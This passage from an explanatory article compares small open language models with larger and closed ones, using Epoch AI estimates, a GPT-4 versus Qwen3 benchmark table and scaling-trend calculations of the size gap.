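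Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer. The memory limit also assumes fairly short texts. Reasoning models may write 20,000 tokens, which takes so much memory that only about 25 billion parameters would fit. The scores don't necessarily come from the 4-bit versions that people run at home, which may store fewer facts. Some of the progress comes from the newer card, which holds larger models.

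Epoch AI's list of findings up to November 2026 has no newer figure for consumer cards. Its 2026 estimates cover open models of any size, most of which are far too big for a home computer. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed models since January. That is a gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026 the delay in cybersecurity skills was six to seven months. Models that fit on one card are nearly always open, so on the same measure they are at least as far behind the best closed models as the best open model is.

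### An old giant and a larger sibling

The apparent effect of newer training depends heavily on the comparison. The table sets two Qwen3 models against GPT-4, using Epoch AI's figures for all but the last row. GPT-4's parameter count is an outside estimate because OpenAI hasn't published it.

| | GPT-4 (2023) | Qwen3 14B (2025) | Qwen3 32B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1.8 trillion | 15 billion | 33 billion |
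| GPQA | 31% | 60% | 67% |
| MMLU-Pro | – | 77% | 80% |
| Artificial Analysis index | – | 45 | 44 |
| Arena rating | 1,275 | – | 1,346 |
| Li's obscure facts | 69% | – | 47% |

Qwen3 32B has about a fiftieth of GPT-4's estimated parameters, but it leads by 36 points on GPQA and would win about 60% of votes against GPT-4. Qwen3 reasoned at length before answering, which helped. But GPT-4 leads by 22 points on Li's recall questions, and Li's trend line suggests that an open model would need about 620 billion parameters to recall as much as GPT-4.

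Newer training also improves larger models, so it narrows the gap within a generation much less. Qwen3 14B is 7 points behind Qwen3 32B on GPQA and 3 points behind on MMLU-Pro, and the two are level on the composite index. The corresponding Qwen2.5 models were 6 points apart on MMLU-Pro, so that gap halved, but the smaller model still makes 1.14 times as many errors as the larger one, down from 1.21 times.

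Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score that a model with 13 billion parameters could typically reach. From the earliest models in their data to the latest, that score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest problems in the MATH test and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. If the logarithms in their formula are natural ones, it implies that a model ten times as large would now reach about 99% on the MATH problems and 76% on MMLU-Pro. The larger model would therefore lead by about 5 points on the MATH problems, where the smaller model would still make more than five times as many errors, and by about 24 points on MMLU-Pro.
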